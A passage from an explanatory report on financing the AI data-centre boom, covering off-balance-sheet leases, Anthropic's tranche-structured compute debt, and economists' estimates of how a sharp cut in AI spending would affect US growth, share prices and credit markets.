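In July 2026, Meta announced a similar venture with the investment manager BlackRock for its 1-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). The project has $12.5 billion of debt against development costs of $14 billion. The guaranteed minimum starts at about $13 billion.

### Commitments missing from balance sheets

Moody's counted $969 billion of future lease payments at the five largest companies at the end of 2025. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not started and so did not appear on the companies' balance sheets, up from $231 billion a year earlier. The $662 billion was equal to 113% of the companies' existing debt, as Moody's measures it.

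That comparison somewhat overstates the eventual debt, because the $662 billion adds up many years of payments without discounting the later ones. But it also leaves out most renewals and guarantees. For Hyperion, it would include the $12.31 billion of initial rent but not the $28 billion guarantee.

The commitments have grown since. Meta had $183 billion of leases yet to start by the end of March 2026. Microsoft's rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year, according to 9fin, a credit news service. 9fin's total for off-balance-sheet commitments is $2.7 trillion, but it covers a wider group of companies, including Nvidia and SpaceX, and adds contracts to buy equipment and supplies. These contracts are real obligations, but the companies receive goods in return, so treating the whole sum as hidden debt is misleading.

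The rating agencies Moody's and S&P disagree about how much the leases affect the companies' credit, according to the capital markets magazine IFR (2026). Moody's warned that the leases could weaken it materially.

### How worrying the hidden leverage is

*The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, compares deals like Hyperion with the off-balance-sheet risks that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. The BIS economists share part of the concern, writing that "leverage does not disappear by being out of sight". But in January 2026 they judged the risks to financial stability moderate, and Van Nieuwerburgh called it premature to say that the sector poses a systemic risk.

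The best reason for calm is the tenants' financial strength. In 2008 the final payers were often households that could not afford their mortgages, whereas the final payer for Hyperion is one of the most profitable companies in the world. The hyperscalers have also historically carried less debt than other large American companies. But many data centres have only one tenant, so losing a single customer could leave the building empty. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers own many of their sites and might abandon the rented ones first if demand fell.

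Private credit funds' exposure also looks modest, since AI loans make up only about 5% of the average fund's lending. But only about a fifth of the funds lend to AI-related companies at all. If the 5% average includes the funds that do not, those that do could have as much as a quarter of their loans in the sector.

Banks may have more at stake than the private credit figures suggest. Broadly similar structures have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, and banks hold about half of it, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮！*, a Chinese summary of a Brookings podcast with Van Nieuwerburgh. The total exceeds all the debt in Morgan Stanley's four-year forecast, so it must cover a wider range of borrowing. The article also misstates Blue Owl's stake in Hyperion, so I would not put much weight on its figures without a better source.

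### Lending to Anthropic

Lending to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, required more confidence than lending to a hyperscaler because Anthropic lacked a long record of profits. It announced a $50 billion computing plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

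Most of it, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A special-purpose vehicle borrows the money in stages, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Funds run by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several banks. The debt has three layers, or tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
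| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Repaid before B; Broadcom covers shortfalls |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before B; Broadcom covers shortfalls |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None beyond the rent and the chips |

If Anthropic stopped paying when the full $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the chips sold for $20 billion, all of the proceeds would go to the A1 and A2 lenders. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, would pay those lenders the remaining $10 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose everything. Broadcom's total payments are capped at a reported $29 billion.

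The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Anthropic will use them through Fluidstack, a cloud company that rents the buildings, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner, carries an interest rate of 7.75%. Epoch AI attributes the rate partly to the risk of construction delays.

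Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier AI computing. Its best evidence is the B lenders, who took on Anthropic's credit risk without a guarantee. But they supplied only 13% of the chip financing, and most of the rest depended on a supplier that profits from the sale. If more deals work this way, a fall in demand could cause suppliers such as Broadcom to lose money on the financing as well as sales.

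By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue had grown to an annual rate of more than $47 billion, which made the loans look much safer. The industry as a whole still needs far more revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that AI infrastructure would need to bring in $3.7 trillion a year within six years to earn a 10% return (Brown, 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*). That would be about 9% of US GDP, although some of the revenue would presumably come from customers abroad.

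## What a sharp cut in spending would do

If AI revenue falls far short of what investors need, companies will eventually build fewer data centres. In *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that a burst AI bubble would "almost surely" cause a recession. He is unsure how deep it would be, but leans towards a worse slump than the one after the 1990s technology boom.

The full argument for a recession has four premises:

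1. Companies could cut AI spending quickly.
2. The cut would hit American producers hard.
3. Share prices would fall, and households would spend less.
4. Borrowers would default, and lenders would respond by cutting back on other loans.

A recession would not need all four. A large enough fall in share prices could cause one without any defaults, for example.

The best-known critics of the boom do not necessarily argue that its end would cause a national recession. Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, concentrates on stalled construction and unpaid debt. In *Premium*, the newsletter's paid edition, he warns of harm to "ordinary people" and years of depression for the technology industry, but he calls his scenarios explorations rather than guarantees. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects the boom to collapse, perhaps slowly, because of investor psychology, unpaid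 bills or both. Such a collapse could happen without a national recession.

### How quickly companies could cut

Much of the demand for new data centres comes from two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In a later *Premium* article, Zitron says that they account for half of the future revenue that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have under contract. He calculates that the two developers must earn or raise $1.25 trillion over four years to pay for the computing they have ordered.

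Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 offers some support for both sides. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company can pay only if it keeps growing fast.

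It has some room to slow down. If revenue grew by only 15% a quarter from now on, Anthropic would still take in more than $895 billion over the next four years, though it has other costs to cover too. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, which is hard to square with the claim in Where's Your Ed At's *Don't Look Up* that both developers lose tens of billions of dollars a year. (Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.)

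Zitron has underestimated AI before. In Bateman and Zitron's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (2025), an interview from November 2025, he said the models "aren't getting better", and they have improved enormously since. His point about customer concentration is stronger. He says the cloud companies' order books have effectively plateaued outside OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, those two customers could be causing both the fast growth in cloud sales and the complaints of scarce capacity, which makes both weak evidence of broad demand.

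Marcus also doubts that the hyperscalers will earn much. He compares them to airlines, with high costs, intense competition and small margins (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). But airlines keep buying aircraft, so poor profits alone would not necessarily bring a sudden stop in spending.

Even if demand collapsed, construction would take time to respond. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board tracked American data centre projects from 2003 to September 2025 (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*). They found that developers had abandoned 33% of planned projects. The others took an average of 11 months to break ground, and a $1 billion project then typically took about 19 months to build.

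The economists ran 1,000 simulations of the projects then in progress. Each simulation randomly cancelled about a third of the projects still in planning, started the rest after the usual delay and spread their costs evenly over construction. Investment up to mid-2026 depended almost entirely on existing plans. The economists' forecasts for 2027 also depended on how many new plans they assumed developers would make, and ranged from about $360 billion to $930 billion a year.

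| New plans, compared with 2024–25 | Annual rate, late 2026 | Annual rate, late 2027 | Contribution to 2027 GDP growth, after imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as many | $413 billion | $357 billion | −0.08 point |
| The same number | $464 billion | $612 billion | 0.20 point |
| Twice as many | $526 billion | $921 billion | 0.53 point |

So if new plans fell by three-quarters, investment would drop by only 14% during 2027 and take less than 0.1 percentage point off growth.

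A real bust would probably be worse, because developers would also abandon more of their existing plans. Brandsaas and colleagues estimate that an abandonment rate of 45%, about the highest for any year in their data, would reduce average investment by 18%. Together with the fall in new plans, that would reduce investment to roughly $290 billion a year at the end of 2027, about 30% less than a year earlier.

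Companies could also finish their buildings but cancel the chips, which account for most of the cost. The simulations do not include this possibility. They have predicted the rise in spending reasonably well. Their mean forecast for the second quarter of 2026 was $370 billion a year, and Furman's slightly broader measure reached $440 billion in the third quarter. But this is little evidence of how well they would predict a fall.

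Politics could also slow construction. After voters backed limits on data centres in the November midterm elections, the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

Forecasts for AI spending differ. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that capital spending at the five largest companies will rise to $1.09 trillion in 2027. The research firm Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

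Wachter and Wachter also calculate that productivity in the AI sector must rise 2.7-fold to justify the investment they expect in 2027. If companies came to expect a smaller gain, they would already own more computers than they wanted, and might cut investment below its pre-boom level until the surplus wore out. AI chips become obsolete within a few years, so the surplus would disappear faster than it did with railways.

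### How much American output would fall

If companies cut above-trend spending by half, they would spend $220 billion less a year. With Furman's import share of 75%, American producers would lose $55 billion of sales, or 0.16% of GDP, and foreign producers would lose the other $165 billion.

Taiwan and South Korea make much of the equipment, so they would probably suffer more than the United States. Neil Shearing, the chief economist of Capital Economics, estimates that a pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth.

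Brandsaas and colleagues use a lower import share of 56%, which would raise the American loss in this example to $97 billion, or nearly 0.3% of GDP. They base that share on 2024 data and assume that buildings account for 30% of spending. Even a direct loss of $97 billion would be too small to cause a recession in an economy growing at a normal rate.

Shearing's colleague Stephen Brown thinks a recession is unlikely as long as demand for AI services stays firm, because developers would then have good reason to finish their current projects. Technology companies have also hired few people during the boom, which limits the number of jobs at risk. Brown's forecast depends on firm demand, which Zitron worries will fail, so their views conflict less than they appear to.

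Import figures also leave out some of the harm to American companies. A sharp fall in orders would reduce Nvidia's profit on chips made abroad, and its share price would probably fall long before the effect appeared in GDP.

### How falling share prices would affect spending

In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates the size of the wealth effect. If the ratio of share prices to company earnings fell from about 40 to 30, slightly above its average from 1989 to 2019, and earnings stayed the same, shares would lose a quarter of their value. American households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose about $10 trillion.

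The standard estimate is that households spend about 2 cents less for every dollar of share wealth they lose. The fall in spending would therefore be:

$10 trillion × 0.02 = $200 billion a year

Bivens estimates the lost spending at 0.65% of GDP, which is slightly less than 0.6% of today's larger GDP. At 3 cents per dollar, it would be about 0.9%. Some of the lost spending would have gone on imports, which reduces the effect on the US economy, but shops and restaurants that lose customers would cut their spending too. Bivens thinks a fall of this size within a year would probably not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession.

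Share prices have already fallen. On 5 November, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in one day, according to Reuters. If American households owned all of those shares and the loss lasted, they would spend about $40 billion less a year, or 0.1% of GDP. On 8 November, Krugman wrote that hyperscaler shares were 27% below their peak. AI shares fell again on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's record-breaking stock market debut, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026).

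A cut in capital spending would not necessarily hurt every technology company's shares. In late October, fear of too much AI spending helped wipe $1 trillion from the Nasdaq 100, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Investors might welcome a hyperscaler spending less, especially if its customers were still paying, but the cut would badly hurt its chip suppliers. Shares would fall most broadly if companies were cutting because AI services could not earn enough to pay for the data centres.

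Furman estimates that if the data centre boom ended and AI share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. He gets these figures by reversing his result for the boom, because the Federal Reserve model he used is roughly symmetrical. In the model, lower interest rates would cushion the fall. If growth would otherwise have been 2%, it would slow to about 1.5% and then 1.75%, so the economy would still be far from a recession.

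Furman calls this "just one model" and asks whether a symmetrical prediction is correct. Three days after publishing the post, he discussed a possible bust with Krugman and Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers. Furman said stock market crashes alone rarely cause recessions, according to Raw Story's *'Terrifies me': Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026).

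The three economists agreed that a bust would affect the US economy mainly through share prices. Krugman noted that Taiwan and South Korea would feel most of the drop in spending. His prediction of a recession therefore presumably relies more on household spending, trouble in credit markets or a poor government response than on lost construction work.

Rounding up aggressively, Bivens estimates that rising share prices and AI investment together added nearly 1% to GDP over a year, and that losing both quickly could bring the economy close to recession. His estimate is larger than Furman's partly because he does not subtract imported equipment or allow for lower interest rates. Fortune's *America is 'flirting with recession' if tech investment slows* reports a similar conclusion from an older scenario by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, in which a technology slump reduced US growth to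 below 1% in 2026.

### Whether losses on loans would deepen the fall

Furman's reversed simulation has no separate shock to lenders. Its equations link spending to factors such as income, wealth and interest rates, and are fitted mainly to ordinary years, when a lender that lost money on one loan usually went on making others. In 2008, heavily indebted lenders had to sell assets and refuse new loans, which pushed prices down further and caused more losses. A model like this can badly underestimate that kind of spiral.

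In *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, tests how large the initial losses might be. He first adds up the debt, counting $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds, $250 billion of loans for particular projects and data centres, $200 billion of private credit, $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, and $35 billion of loans secured on chips and similar equipment. If none of these overlap, the total is about $1.07 trillion.

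Hepp then assumes that AI-related shares lose $10–14 trillion of their value. Strong companies would pay more to borrow but keep paying their debts, while weaker projects would lose tenants, break loan conditions or fail to refinance. He estimates permanent credit losses of $60–140 billion, which is 6–13% of the debt he counts but only about 1% of the fall in share values.

Most of the losses would fall first on private credit funds and specialised AI lenders, whose investors include pension plans and university endowments. Banks would usually have the right to be repaid before those funds. Many of the funds do not depend on short-term borrowing, so they would not face a 2008-style run and could recognise their losses slowly.

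Hepp's stress test is an illustration rather than a forecast. It leaves out guarantees from suppliers because he could not measure them reliably, and some of them, such as Broadcom's promise to Anthropic's lenders, are worth least when lenders need them. The estimate also covers only losses on existing debt. The damage to the wider economy would depend on how far lenders then refused credit to other borrowers.

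Zitron expects a worse outcome. He argues that if construction slows drastically, most of the $178.5 billion that American data centres borrowed in 2025 will go unpaid, because projects cannot repay their loans until they open and earn revenue. Defaults on that one year's lending would total at least $90 billion. Losses would be smaller, since lenders could sell the land, buildings and power connections, but they could still use up much of Hepp's range. Zitron also expects banks to stop financing data centres, which would bring construction closer to a halt.

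Long construction times make the fall in spending more gradual, but they are bad for some lenders. A project that is two years late may miss its loan payments even while it still employs electricians.

Bivens saw little sign of dangerous borrowing in figures to the end of 2025. Companies were paying for most AI investment out of their profits, so a fall in share prices would mainly hurt shareholders, as it did in 2001. That evidence is weaker now because borrowing has risen. According to Hepp, hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025 and passed that amount by the middle of 2026. Bernstein told Krugman and Furman that opaque borrowing and circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, could make a bust worse.

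### What happened after earlier booms

In a November 2026 *Premium* article, Zitron wrote that bubbles are "always, without fail, destructive". Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS studied six earlier investment booms and found that economic growth in the year after each boom was, on average, more than 1 percentage point lower than its average during the boom. The booms were in Australian mining, Canadian oil, Japanese commercial property, American technology and, twice, American oil.

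A slowdown of that size would be about twice Furman's estimate for the first year. An economy that had been growing at 2% would still grow at just under 1%. But that size is an average of slowdowns that varied widely, and the worst came after the dot-com boom, which most resembles the current one.

We cannot learn much about the AI boom from six earlier ones. Some slowdown after a boom is almost inevitable, because the boom itself raised growth while it lasted. Other problems also hit the economy at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of each slowdown the end of the boom caused. The American oil boom of the 1970s ended in 1981, when the Federal Reserve was holding interest rates very high to control inflation, and the economy slowed after the dot-com boom partly because of the September 2001 attacks.

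An AI bust might hurt the United States less than the dot-com bust did. Shearing points out that American factories made more of the equipment in the 1990s, so the country suffered more when orders fell. But the BIS economists warn that a large fall in share prices and hidden debt could make the damage worse than you would expect from past booms.

The government's response would also matter. Bivens blames much of the slow recovery after 2008 on government spending cuts rather than on the financial crisis itself, so a weak response could turn a mild recession into a long one. Krugman expects unemployment to stay high for several years even if the recession is short, and thinks the White House and Congress would fail to agree on a stimulus if the bust came within two years. Furman is less sure, since President Trump spent heavily during the Covid pandemic and might like to send out cheques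 again. Bernstein notes that the budget deficit already exceeds 6% of GDP.

Furman worries most that companies, which usually rehire as a recession ends, might use AI instead this time. None of the growth estimates above include that possibility.
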